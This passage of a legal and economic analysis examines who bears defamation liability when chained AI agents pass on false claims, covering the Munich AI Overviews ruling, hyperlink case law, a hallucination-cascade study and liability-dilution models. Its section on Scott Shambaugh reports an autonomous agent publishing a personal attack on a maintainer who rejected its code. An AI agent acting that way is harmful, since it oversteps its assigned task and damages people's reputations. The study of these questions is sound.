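Applying the four questions to Northgate reveals no departure, because each step served the buyer's goal of getting information about a contractor. Alpha's agent collected the information, Beta's summarised it and Gamma's put it in a report. The framework's separate rule for people who follow an AI's advice is more useful. Yao considers it functionally negligent misrepresentation to present a wrong answer with false certainty and no source, which fairly describes Gamma's report. But that rule protects the person who relied on the advice, so it would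 help the buyer more than Northgate.

Yao's comparison with contractors also risks rewarding people who stay uninvolved in what their agents do. Yao answers that users who knowingly grant broad autonomy may bear a share of the loss, and that even an informed choice of autonomous mode does not permit an agent to invent defamatory allegations. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against the results of actual cases.

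### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun offered the project a small performance improvement. As Willison (2026) recounts, the contribution was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed it. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

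Shambaugh described what followed in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for AI agents that keep working with little supervision. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog often about its work, and manage its own reminders. When the agent mentioned a comment on one of its contributions, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication and, according to The Decoder, apologised.

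The Shamblog reports that the agent worked for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh regards this as good evidence that nobody was steering the agent at the time, though it does not rule out an earlier instruction to hit back at critics.

Yao divides the incident into stages. The operator first delegated a lawful task. The agent then responded to a rejected contribution with a personal attack, which moved towards a "frolic", the legal term for a departure from the assigned work. Finally, it published the attack without confirmation. Yao would base the operator's liability on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether there were warning signs. A developer or deployer might still bear most of the liability if the system allowed publication without any review.

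The operator's account makes it hard to argue that the agent was on a frolic, acting outside its assigned work. An employer who tells an employee to write publicly about work, and to answer comments without asking, should expect that the employee might publish an angry reply. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the post appeared. If the operator had read it by then, a court might treat the delay as approval. It is less clear that the post was defamatory, because an accusation of prejudice may be an opinion, and in American law an opinion is defamatory only if it implies false facts.

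Shambaugh would struggle to bring a claim because he does not know who the operator is. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator also deleted the virtual machine on which the agent ran. Yao's rule about missing logs does not help when nobody can identify the defendant. Shambaugh has called for rules that let people trace agents to their owners, and operator liability would achieve little without such rules.

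A second false claim followed when the technology site Ars Technica covered the attack and attributed several quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. Shambaugh guesses that its staff asked a chatbot for quotes from his blog, which blocks AI scrapers, and that the chatbot invented some when it could not open the page. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes, and its senior AI reporter apologised. The one quotation that Shambaugh reproduces is a mild remark about what AI agents can do, so it probably did his reputation little harm. If it had been damaging, he could have sued a named publisher without finding out which chatbot was involved.

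### Dividing the loss among separate companies

When each agent belongs to a different company, there is no longer a single defendant under the operator view. Gamma is not automatically responsible for Alpha's agent, because buying findings from Alpha makes Alpha a supplier, not an employee. Gamma is responsible for what its own agent told the buyer and for any carelessness in choosing its suppliers. Agency law makes agents responsible to their principals for the subagents they appoint. By analogy, Gamma might be responsible to the buyer for Alpha's and Beta's work, but Northgate is not Gamma's principal.

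Suppose Northgate proves its case against all three, and a jury puts 50 per cent of the blame on Alpha, 20 per cent on Beta and 30 per cent on Gamma. Under joint and several liability, Northgate can collect the whole $100,000 from Gamma. Gamma can then seek contribution, meaning repayment of the others' shares, and recover $50,000 from Alpha and $20,000 from Beta.

Under joint and several liability, Gamma and Beta have to cover Alpha's half if Alpha is bankrupt. If a court splits that half in proportion to their own blame, Gamma pays $60,000 in total and Beta pays $40,000. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so Northgate loses the $50,000 that Alpha can't pay. Many American states have limited joint and several liability, for instance by exempting defendants who bear only a small part of the blame.

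Gabison and Xian explain that courts dislike dividing damages by each provider's share of the harm because the shares are hard to estimate. Setting percentages like those above would probably require competing expert testimony. Gabison and Xian also warn that placing all the liability on a team's coordinating agent gives the providers of the other agents no reason to improve them. Contribution claims partly solve this by making those providers bear some of the cost.

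The companies can also decide by contract who bears the losses. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. Alpha's terms might oblige Beta to cover any lawsuit over Alpha's findings. Northgate signed nothing, so the clause would not reduce what Alpha owes it, but Beta would bear the final cost of a mistake that Alpha was better placed to prevent. Gamma may have a contract only with Beta, in which case any promise from Alpha would have to reach Gamma through that contract. An indemnity is also worth very little if the company that promised it is bankrupt.

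Gabison and Xian favour contracts of this sort, but they note, drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, that courts and legislators must first settle who is liable when there is no contract. Insurance could help when a supplier is bankrupt. Yao reports that insurers have begun selling policies for AI liability and suggests that they could charge less for systems with good logs and approval steps.

### What the model's developer owes

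Alpha may have built its agent on a model from a much larger company, which would make that company an attractive defendant. Many scholars want to treat AI failures as product defects subject to strict liability. According to Gabison and Xian, this approach fits the idea that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply, since users may be unable to spot or repair a defect.

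Strict product liability would probably not help Northgate. American courts generally use it to compensate for physical injury and damage to property, and Northgate has suffered neither. Northgate would have to sue the developer for defamation or negligence and prove fault. The same limit weakens Yao's proposal to make developers strictly liable for agents on a frolic, at least where the agent harms only somebody's reputation or income.

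Developers can foresee that their models will sometimes confuse two firms, even if they cannot predict which two. Yao accepts that this general foreseeability may establish a duty of care, but argues that it does not settle how a court should divide the blame. Kolt's test, which is based on who could have prevented the harm, gives a more definite answer. Alpha could have had its agent compare registration numbers, and the developer had no way of knowing that Alpha would use the model to match firms with fines. Beta's case might be different. If the model tends to drop words such as "appears to" when it summarises, Beta could discover this by testing, but the developer is better placed to correct it for everyone.

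A developer has a stronger case against being held responsible when it supplies only one of several models than when it controls the whole agent. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The attack on Shambaugh would fit this description fairly easily, because the agent chose a person and wrote about him. Northgate would have to persuade a court that a mistaken sentence in a message from Alpha's agent to Beta's was an action against Northgate.

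## Whether an agent passes on a claim or makes a new one

Distributor liability and Section 230 protect a company only for words that somebody else supplied. If Beta's agent added something, Beta originated that addition and cannot use either protection for it. The difference matters less under the republication rule, because anyone who repeats a claim is liable on the same terms as its author. Even then, a company that made the claim itself cannot argue that it reasonably trusted a supplier. A jury dividing the blame among three operators will also want to know which operator's agent wrote each part.

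### From a link to a new conclusion

Suppose Beta's agent has received Alpha's sentence, "Northgate Roofing appears to have been fined for fraud." Another supplier has told it, correctly, that Northgate's contract with the city ended in May. The table lists six things the agent might do, roughly in order of how much the agent adds.

| What Beta's agent does | What it sends to Gamma | What it has added |
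|---|---|---|
| Links | "Alpha has a finding about Northgate Roofing," with a link | Nothing about Northgate |
| Quotes | "Alpha reports: 'Northgate Roofing appears to have been fined for fraud.'" | Nothing |
| Paraphrases | "Northgate Roofing has apparently received a fine for fraud." | Wording |
| Drops a qualification | "Northgate Roofing was fined for fraud." | Certainty |
| Merges sources | "Northgate Roofing apparently lost its city contract because of a fraud fine." | A cause |
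| Draws a new conclusion | "Northgate Roofing cheats its customers." | A habit of dishonesty |

The leading decision on links is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Crookes v. Newton* (2011). Jon Newton ran a website in British Columbia, and one of his articles linked to pages that allegedly defamed Wayne Crookes. Six of the nine judges held that a link alone is never publication, partly because a link does not convey the page's content and the person who links to a page does not control it.

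The other three judges agreed that Crookes should lose but would have protected links less. Chief Justice McLachlin and Justice Fish thought that a link should count as publication if the text around it adopts or endorses the specific content. Justice Deschamps asked whether Newton had deliberately made the content readily available, and whether anybody had then read and understood it. She thought a link to another site's home page did not make the content readily available, but a link straight to the article did. She still ruled against Crookes on the direct link because she could not infer that anybody had read the article through it, although visitors had viewed Newton's site 1,788 times.

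The judgment leaves some doubt about links that a receiving agent opens by itself. Justice Deschamps thought it relevant whether a link opens automatically. Mondaq notes that Justice Abella, writing for the majority, declined to rule on automatic links that display another site's content on the linking page.

Quoting or paraphrasing an accusation goes further than linking to it, because the agent repeats the accusation itself, but an accurate quotation or paraphrase doesn't change the meaning. Beta did change the meaning by deleting "appears to", which turned Alpha's description of the evidence into a statement that the event happened. If Alpha had found a real but ambiguous entry in a regulator's database, its sentence could have been a fair summary of that entry, but Beta's would still have been false. Beta's deletion might therefore count as a material contribution under Section 230, even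 though Alpha's sentence was probably already defamatory.

Alpha's own mistake belongs near the bottom of the table because its agent created the accusation by attributing one firm's fine to another.

### The Munich judgment

Google's AI made the same kind of mistake in the case behind LG München I (2026), the Bavarian ruling on AI Overviews. A Munich regional court issued the judgment on 28 May 2026 (case 26 O 869/26). The claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints and one of its subsidiaries. The publisher sells through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When users typed the shop's name, Google's autocomplete offered to add the German word for "scam". In January 2026 the AI Overview for the suggested search began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices, and accused it of luring customers into subscription traps and changing its name to avoid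 detection.

The overview also linked the publishers to other companies. According to a sworn statement, the publishers had no connection to those companies. Google offered no substantial evidence against that statement. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they complained again through its online form. On 10 February the search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

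German law distinguishes between direct interferers, who infringe someone's rights themselves, and indirect interferers, who contribute to someone else's infringement. Claimants can get an injunction against either without proving fault. German courts have treated search engines as indirect interferers, which have to act only after a specific complaint about an obvious violation, a standard close to distributor liability. A company is directly liable if it adopts the content as its own, which courts find it has done if a reasonable average user would think it had visibly taken responsibility for the content.

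The Munich court held Google directly liable. PPC Land groups the court's reasons into three, one of which was that the overviews had their own wording and structure. They answered the user's question, sorted the alleged misconduct under headings that none of the sources used, and advised readers what to do. The court attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the AI and alone controlled its algorithms.

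The court gave more weight to the fact that some of the claims appeared on none of the linked pages. None of those pages connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of switching between those names. Its last reason was that the publishers would otherwise have had too little protection. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages over statements those owners had never made. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, victims of less obvious ones would have had nobody to sue.

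Google relied on two decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In 2018 the court held that search engines have no general duty to check the pages they list, because people need search engines to use the internet and search companies usually have no contact with whoever wrote those pages. The Munich judges replied that ordinary links already make the internet usable without an overview, and that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. The 2013 decision concerned autocomplete, which the Munich judges distinguished because it suggests a question, while an overview supplies an answer. The judges did not decide whether Google has to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained.

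Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a statement does not become harmless because further research could disprove it. German law already protects people against false front-page headlines, even if the article inside is accurate, because some readers see only the front page. The overview made sense on its own, and nothing in it indicated that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. Judge Durkin rejected a similar argument in Keene's case a few months later.

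The injunction carries fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had pointed out that the original texts no longer appeared, but the court thought the software might produce them again. The publishers lost on two statements. One was a claim that they worked with a debt collector. They had not disproved it, and the court did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it. The other statement was in neither overview, though readers might have inferred it.

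Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (12 June 2026). In injunction proceedings of this kind, appeals end at the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice is more likely to consider the issue in another case. Vetrugno identifies a possible case in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*. In May 2026, a court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court. He also mentions a 2025 ruling in which a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim that a chatbot had made up.

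The Munich ruling would help Northgate stop Gamma from repeating the accusation. It would help less in recovering damages for the lost contract, because German law generally requires fault for damages and the Munich publishers did not seek any.

### A faithful summary of a false source

If a website had falsely accused the publishers of running subscription traps, and the overview had summarised the page accurately, most of the court's reasoning would not have applied. The claim would have appeared in a linked source, and the publishers could have sued the website's owner. The court thought Google could easily compare the summary with its source, but that comparison would have revealed no error. The only reason left would have been that Google had used its own words.

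The judgment suggests that this might be enough. Some of the accusations, such as that the publishers ignored letters and demanded money from customers who had already paid, may have come from customer reviews. The court still treated them as Google's own statements because Google had used words that the reviews did not contain. It also expected Google to prove the accusations, and held that reviews by unknown users proved nothing.

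That passage is weak support for a general rule. It is a few sentences long and concerns an overview that had already confused the publishers with other firms. Google also had not shown that the reviews contained the accusations. PPC Land reports that a Frankfurt court accepted in 2025 that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the summary was not false.

A broad rule is defensible when a victim wants only an injunction. If Beta's agent accurately paraphrases a false newspaper article, an order to stop places little burden on Beta and prevents further harm. The case for it is weaker when the victim wants damages. A newspaper that prints a wire story without substantial change usually pays nothing if it had no reason to suspect a mistake. Making Beta pay when its agent changed the wording but kept the meaning would be harsh, and would encourage companies to copy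 text mechanically even where a summary would be clearer.

### How claims change between agents

Researchers can measure whether agents do keep the meaning. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of language models, half with two agents and half with three, and evaluated all 1,250 answers. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, and the ten topics included photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each later agent saw the original question and every earlier answer before writing its own. The researchers split the answers into single factual claims, compared these with reference facts, and also had a language model judge them. They gave each answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, with lower scores meaning fewer unsupported claims.

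In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Accuracy, which measures how well the claims agree with the reference facts, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Both can fall together because an agent can lower its hallucination score by deleting or softening doubtful statements, and it may lose some true details in the process.

To find out what had happened, the researchers looked for each claim's closest match in the next agent's answer:

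| What the next agent did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 35.2% |
| Left a false claim as it was | 21.3% |
| Weakened a false claim | 19.4% |
| Deleted a claim | 11.4% |
| Made a false claim worse | 7.3% |
| Spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| Changed a claim in some other way | 1.6% |

In the experiment, the next agent corrected or weakened more than half of the claims, but Northgate's chances were probably not that good. The models in the experiment had presumably learned a lot about photosynthesis in training, whereas Beta's agent is unlikely to have known anything about one roofing firm, and it had not seen the regulator's notice.

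The choice of models may also explain part of the fall in the hallucination score. The averages imply that GPT-5.3, which had the worst score, always wrote first in the main experiment, and that LLaMA, which had the best, wrote last in every three-agent chain. When Jamshidi and colleagues tried all six orders, the chains ending with LLaMA finished at 0.263 and 0.271, and those ending with GPT-5.3 at 0.326 and 0.338. Adding a third agent may therefore help less than the main experiment suggests.

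For a court, the table has two gaps. It has no row for true claims that stayed true, so it does not show how often agents pass claims on unchanged. The researchers looked for each of the earlier agent's claims in the next answer, so the table also misses claims that the later agent invented. It does show that agents asked to improve an answer often alter what they receive. If Beta wants to call its agent a mere conduit, it will need evidence of what the agent did with the sentence about Northgate.

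### Is everything a language model writes new?

A language model writes its output piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it calculates from the text so far, even when the output matches its input word for word. One could conclude that an agent built on such a model never merely relays a claim, and that Beta is the author of everything its agent sends, including exact quotations.

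That conclusion is too broad. A typist who copies a letter also produces every word afresh, but nobody thinks the typist has made the claims in it. Defamation law is concerned with what readers come to believe about a person, and they will believe the same thing whether software generated the sentence or copied it from a file. Treating all output as new would also give Beta no reason to prefer an agent that quotes accurately to one that embellishes.

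The objection does identify a practical danger, that a generated quotation may differ from the original. Beta can deal with this by having ordinary code insert the quotation, or by comparing the generated one with the original before sending it.

At the other extreme, Google argued in Munich that the overview only displayed information from third parties. On that view, an agent makes no claim of its own if all its information came from elsewhere. But the overview would have been false even if every detail of the law firm's warning had been true.

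This suggests that an agent makes a new claim if its output, as a reasonable reader would understand it, could be false even if everything the agent received were true. Otherwise, the agent passes a claim on. No court has adopted this test in these terms, but it gives the right answer in the Ninth Circuit's examples of the deleted "not" and the corrected spelling.

Alpha's agent made a new claim, because the regulator's notice was true and the agent's sentence about Northgate was false. Beta's agent made another, as shown by its mention of a fine that nobody imposed. Gamma's agent passed on what it received. But the test only identifies who made a claim about Northgate, and Gamma may still lose a distributor's protection because it vouched for the accusation by presenting it in its own voice.

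A court would have to apply the test to each statement separately, as the Munich judges did, because an agent writing a fifty-sentence report may pass on forty-nine claims and invent one.

### Borderline cases

An agent can make a new claim by leaving something out, which is why the test is what a reader would understand. Suppose a source reports that prosecutors charged Northgate's owner with fraud in 2019 and that a jury acquitted her in 2020. An agent that repeats only the charge has written a true sentence, but it has made a new claim because most readers will think that the charge is still open or ended badly for her. An agent also makes a new claim if it drops a date, so that an old lawsuit sounds current.

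Cases where an agent drops an attribution are harder to classify. If Alpha's message reads "A blog says that Northgate was fined" and Beta's agent writes "Northgate was fined", Beta has made a new claim, because Alpha's message could be true even if the blog was wrong. If Alpha writes "Northgate was fined" and Beta's agent repeats the sentence without naming Alpha, the claim about Northgate hasn't changed. But Gamma can't consider how reliable Alpha is, which may matter when judging whether Beta took enough care.

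An agent may also place two true statements side by side: "Northgate Roofing's contract with the city ended in May. In the same month, the regulator fined a roofing firm for fraud." Some readers will infer that Northgate was the firm fined. The Munich court would ban an implied claim only if it was factual and readers could not avoid drawing it. That limit is sensible here too, because agents that summarise the news place unrelated facts next to each other all the time. Beta might escape responsibility for these two sentences, but probably not if its agent had put them under the heading "Northgate's troubles".

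Translation can change a claim without any visible editing. German law distinguishes an *Ordnungswidrigkeit*, a regulatory offence such as a parking violation, from a crime. If an agent reads that a firm committed an *Ordnungswidrigkeit* and writes in English that the firm committed a crime, it has made a new accusation, even if it translated every other word correctly.

The hardest cases are small changes in confidence. Two careful editors could rank "may have been fined", "appears to have been fined" and "was reportedly fined" differently. A court could ask whether the change would have mattered to somebody making the decision. If the buyer testifies that "appears to" would have prompted a call to the regulator, Beta's deletion mattered. If the buyer would have cancelled at the first mention of fraud, Beta can argue that Northgate would have lost the contract even if Beta had kept Alpha's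 wording.

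## Which rule gives the parties reason to check claims

The rule that decides who pays for a false claim also affects how hard companies try to catch false claims. A company will usually spend money on checking only if it expects to save more than it spends. Perry's economic case for an originator-only rule uses this reasoning.

### How sharing liability can weaken it

Suppose any one of three people could prevent a $1,000 loss by spending $500. Someone who expected to owe the whole $1,000 would spend the $500. But if all three share the loss equally, each expects to owe about $333, so none spends $500 and the loss happens. Economists call this dilution of liability.

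Reposting a statement online is different, because each repost reaches new readers and adds to the harm. Perry uses a model to show that dilution can still occur. An originator posts a false statement to 100 contacts, and each person who reads it adds $1 of harm. Two per cent of readers repost it, each to 100 new people. After seven rounds it has reached 12,700 people. Everyone in the chain leading to a reader splits that reader's $1 equally. The originator owes all of the first $100, half of the next $200, a third of the next $400 and so on, for a total of $2,300, or 18 per cent of the harm.

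Suppose that $1,400 of research would have shown the statement to be false. An originator who is solely liable has reason to do the research if four rounds are foreseeable, because they cause $1,500 of harm. An originator who shares liability has reason to do it only if all seven are foreseeable. The people who repost have even less reason to check, because someone who reposts directly from the originator owes about 17 per cent of the harm that follows from the repost. Perry adds that suing everybody costs far more than suing one person.

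In the model, no two people share a contact, but dilution still occurs without this assumption. When audiences increasingly overlap, the originator owes only 27 per cent after seven rounds. Dilution matters much less if the originator is a newspaper with a million readers, since its liability for the first publication is reason enough to check.

More importantly, Perry's network has many branches, and stopping one person from reposting leaves the others in place, so only the originator can prevent the whole harm. In the Northgate pipeline, the accusation had only one route to the buyer, so Gamma could have stopped it as completely as Alpha could. This makes dilution a more direct risk in pipelines, but it also weakens the case for choosing the originator as the liable party.

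### The Northgate example in numbers

Suppose one in 1,000 of the claims Gamma puts in its reports is a false accusation that costs its victim $100,000. The expected harm is then $100 per claim. Alpha could prevent it for $40 per claim by having an employee read each source document, and Gamma could prevent it for $5 per claim by looking the firm up in a public register. Beta has no affordable way to check.

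These figures are invented. The example also assumes that either check catches every error, every victim sues and wins, every company can pay, and each company expects the others not to check. The best outcome is for Gamma alone to check, which costs $5 a claim. If nobody checks, each claim costs $100 on average.

| Rule | Alpha expects to owe if nobody checks | Gamma expects to owe if nobody checks | Who checks | Total cost per claim |
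|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Alpha is liable | $100 | $0 | Alpha | $40 |
| All three share equally | $33 | $33 | Gamma | $5 |
| Shares follow fault: Alpha 50%, Beta 20%, Gamma 30% | $50 | $30 | Alpha and Gamma | $45 |
| Negligence, with Alpha and Gamma both at fault | $50 | $50 | Alpha and Gamma | $45 |
| Negligence, with only Gamma at fault | $0 | $100 | Gamma | $5 |

When the three companies share liability equally, Alpha's liability is diluted and it stops checking, as Perry's argument implies. But this is an improvement, because Gamma does the same job for $35 less. Dillbary (2013) argues in *Tortfest* that dilution can be useful in this way. In one example, each camper in a forest could spend $40 to avoid starting a fire that would destroy a $90 cabin. If there is only one camper, he should spend the money. With three campers, the precautions would cost $120, which is more than the cabin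 is worth, and sharing the liability leads all three to skip them.

If Gamma's check cost $35 instead, nobody would check, because neither Alpha nor Gamma would spend more than its $33 share. The cost would then rise to $100 a claim.

If shares follow fault, Alpha checks when its share is above 40 per cent and Gamma checks when its share is above 5 per cent. A jury could easily give Alpha more than 40 per cent because its agent made the original mistake. Both companies would then pay for checks when one check is enough.

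Juries may also assign fault with little regard to who could have checked the claim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. About 36 per cent put some of the blame on the AI system. When the researchers explained that software cannot bear legal fault, participants often moved that blame to the system's user or to the victim. None of the cases was about defamation, but something similar could happen to Northgate. If jurors moved a fifth of the blame to the buyer for not calling the regulator, and each company paid only its own share, Alpha's expected bill would drop from $50 to $40, and checking would no longer save it money.

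### Why negligence gives two answers

Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) describe the American judge Learned Hand's test of negligence, under which people are careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Here that product is $100. Alpha's check costs $40 and Gamma's costs $5, so a court that judged each company separately would find both careless, and if they split the loss, each has reason to check.

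A court could instead ask which precaution would have been cheapest overall and blame only Gamma. Gamma would then be liable for the whole $100, so it would spend $5 to check. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, reach a similar result in a model of two firms that dump waste at the same site. Both firms take the right amount of care if courts set the standard of care correctly and apply joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect everything from any liable firm. A careful firm owes nothing, so a careless one cannot shift part of the damages to it. Northgate normally has to prove fault in defamation, so this result weakens the dilution argument there, but only if the court can work out whose check was cheapest.

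The assumption that each company expects the others not to check matters a good deal. If Alpha and Gamma would split the loss but each relies on the other to check, neither does. This is less likely when all three companies share the loss equally, because Gamma, if it knows Alpha's costs, can work out that Alpha won't spend $40 to save $33.

Negligence can also let a firm keep publishing claims that cause more harm than the firm earns in profit. Suppose Alpha earns $50 from a claim and spends the required $40 on checking, but the claim still causes an average of $20 in harm. Alpha makes $10 and carries on, while Northgate and firms like it bear the $20 loss. Under strict liability, Alpha would have to pay for that harm, so it would lose $10 on average and stop selling such claims.

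### Placing liability on the least-cost avoider

Economists often recommend making the least-cost avoider liable, meaning whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. In this example that is Gamma, which has the cheapest check. The view that a company answers for what its own agent tells people therefore works well here, because Northgate would start with Gamma.

An originator-only rule could lead to the same result if Alpha paid Gamma to check. Gamma would need at least $5 a claim, and Alpha would pay up to $40 to avoid doing the checking itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a similar bargain between an AI provider and the firms that use its model. In that bargain, making the provider liable raises its fees but does not change how much anyone invests in safety.

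In that model the provider negotiates directly with each firm over both fees and safety. But Alpha may have a contract only with Beta and may never have heard of Gamma. Even if Alpha found Gamma and paid it to search the register, Alpha would need a way to tell whether Gamma had done so. The choice of rule therefore matters more in a long chain of companies that don't know each other than between two that deal with each other regularly.

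The least-cost avoider can also be hard to identify. Perry points out that companies may not know in advance which of them it is, and that afterwards that company has no reason to say so. Gamma is unlikely to admit that a $5 search would have saved Northgate's contract. Dillbary discusses one solution, which is to hold every careless company liable to the victim and then let the others recover the full amount from the least-cost avoider. Northgate would not have to know anyone's costs, although the companies would have to argue about them later.

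Some errors are easy to prevent only if two companies cooperate. Suppose the register can be searched only by registration number, which Alpha's agent saw but did not pass on. Alpha could send the number for $1, and Gamma could then search for $5. If only Gamma is liable, Alpha has no reason to send the number unless Gamma pays for it, and if only Alpha is liable, Gamma has no reason to search. Sharing the liability gives both companies a reason to act. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) similarly argues for holding developers and deployers jointly liable, because fixing a model's errors may require both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several companies can each reduce a harm, any company that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in reducing it.

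### How often Perry's exceptions would apply

Perry would let victims sue the people who first repeated a statement if nobody can identify the originator or the originator cannot pay. Repeaters would also be liable if the originator could not have foreseen who would repeat the statement or which audience it would reach. If these situations are common among agents, an originator-only rule with Perry's exceptions would often hold repeaters liable, as the republication rule does.

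The originator of a false claim may often be unknown. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon": companies can see little of the AI supply chain beyond the firms they have contracts with. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also concludes that no company has a complete picture. Both works cover the chain from a model's developer to its users. Agents that pick up one another's posts on open websites could be even harder to trace.

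Perry's exception for unknown originators would have the useful side effect of giving companies reason to keep track of their suppliers, because a company that repeated a claim can escape liability by identifying its source. But the exception makes only the first repeater liable, here Beta, which is the one company without an affordable check. In a pipeline, the exception would work better if it also made Gamma liable.

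An originator without much money has less reason to check, because it cannot lose more than it owns. If Alpha owns $30,000 and one claim in 1,000 leads to a lawsuit, it expects to lose at most $30 a claim and won't spend $40 on checking. Alpha would need to have more than $40,000 to lose before checking made sense, while Gamma would need only $5,000 if it were solely liable. Perry thinks online speakers are often unable to pay because most are ordinary individuals. Companies that sell research may be better able to pay, but a company set up to hold a single agent might own almost nothing.

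In Kornhauser and Revesz's model, one firm's insolvency can push so much liability onto its partner that the partner also behaves as if it had nothing left to lose. They call this a domino effect. But Gamma would probably keep making a check that costs only $5.

Unforeseeable repetition should be rare when Alpha sells findings for use in other companies' reports. It is more likely when an agent finds a rough note on a shared site and presents it as fact. Perry would make the repeater pay for the resulting harm. This does not reduce the originator's liability, because the originator is not liable for harm it could not foresee.

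### When checking or keeping records increases a company's risk

Liability can also give companies reason to learn less. Under distributor liability, searching the register would cost Gamma $5 and save it nothing, and an unclear result might count as a warning. Where liability requires recklessness or worse, Henderson and colleagues expect developers to similarly avoid investigating what their models output or why.

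They propose that courts stop asking about anyone's state of mind when AI produces the statement. A company would be liable only if it had not used standard practices for reducing false statements when designing its system, and following recognised best practices would protect it. A company would then gain nothing by deliberately staying ignorant. However, this would give large companies a lot of influence over what counts as standard, which is the problem Goldman saw in *Walters*.

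*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes treating developers as knowing about any risk recorded in their system's logs or their own risk assessments. This would cover a company that ignored its own warnings, but it might encourage others to keep no logs.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies hide the results of investigations because they could prove negligence. It recommends disclosure requirements and an anonymous system for reporting incidents. A liability rule that makes Gamma compensate Northgate first would also help, because Gamma would need records to recover anything from Alpha or Beta. Alpha has less reason to keep records that would expose its own mistake, so a legal duty to keep them would matter most for companies like Alpha.

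Gamma can also avoid liability by leaving out accusations, including true ones. It has reason to do so whenever checking an accusation costs more than including it earns, so more true warnings are at risk when checks are expensive. Henderson and colleagues worry that systems that say only good things about people could conceal the truth about a sexual predator. They cite a 1997 California case in which a school district faced liability for negligently giving such a man a favourable reference. By analogy, the buyer might sue Gamma for carelessly describing a fraudulent contractor as honest. The risk of such a suit discourages false praise but does much less to discourage silence.

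Section 230 creates a different problem, because a company may lose its immunity by improving its model. Henderson and colleagues point out that if a company pays contractors to write training examples that steer a model away from harmful answers, the output starts to look like the company's own speech. Copying other people's text is legally safer but can be more dangerous. They mention a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a website's list of things *not* to do.

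They suggest relying on another part of the statute, Section 230(c)(2), which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. In their view, trying to remove falsehoods should not make a company liable if it would not otherwise be. They accept that courts may not extend this protection to text the company created itself.

### What depends on the cost of checking

Some of these conclusions don't depend on the numbers. If a company owes nothing for an error and nobody pays it to check, it has no direct financial reason to protect a stranger like Northgate, though it may check to keep its customers. When companies split a fixed loss, none of them has a stronger reason to check than it would if it bore the whole loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that companies that deploy AI check less as their share of the harm falls, and stop checking as it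 approaches zero.

The choice of Gamma as least-cost avoider is much less certain. If Alpha's check caught every error, Gamma would remain the cheaper choice only if its register search caught more than 65 per cent of them. At 65 per cent, the $5 search plus $35 of remaining harm would equal the cost of Alpha's check.

The number of companies using the same finding also matters. Alpha can check a finding once for all its customers, while they would each have to search the register. With more than eight customers, Alpha's single check costs less than all of theirs combined. More customers also quickly offset the dilution of Alpha's incentive to check. If two separate pipelines use the finding and Alpha owes a third of the loss in each, it expects to owe $67, so a $40 check is worthwhile. Perry's preference for holding the originator liable therefore suits widely sold findings better than a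 finding that reaches one buyer through one chain.

Finally, many victims never discover why they lost a contract. If Alpha alone is liable, it stops checking once fewer than 40 per cent of victims sue successfully. Gamma stops checking below 15 per cent if all three companies share liability equally, and below 5 per cent if it alone is liable.

Nobody has measured what such checks cost in working pipelines, how many errors they catch or how often victims sue. Legislators who made one company bear all the liability would therefore have to guess. A court applying a negligence rule could hear evidence about the particular companies involved, but Schäfer and Schönenberger note that proving negligence can be difficult and expensive.

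## What provenance records can show about a claim's path

A court can compare the care that Alpha, Beta and Gamma took only if it has evidence of what each company's agent received, changed and sent. A provenance record can supply much of that evidence. It is a set of data attached to a claim, and each company adds an entry when its agent handles the claim. A useful entry has at least these fields:

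- a claim identifier, which is a unique code for one statement
- the originating agent and its operator
- the evidence for the claim, such as a document or a link to one
- the support status, meaning whether anybody has checked the claim, and how
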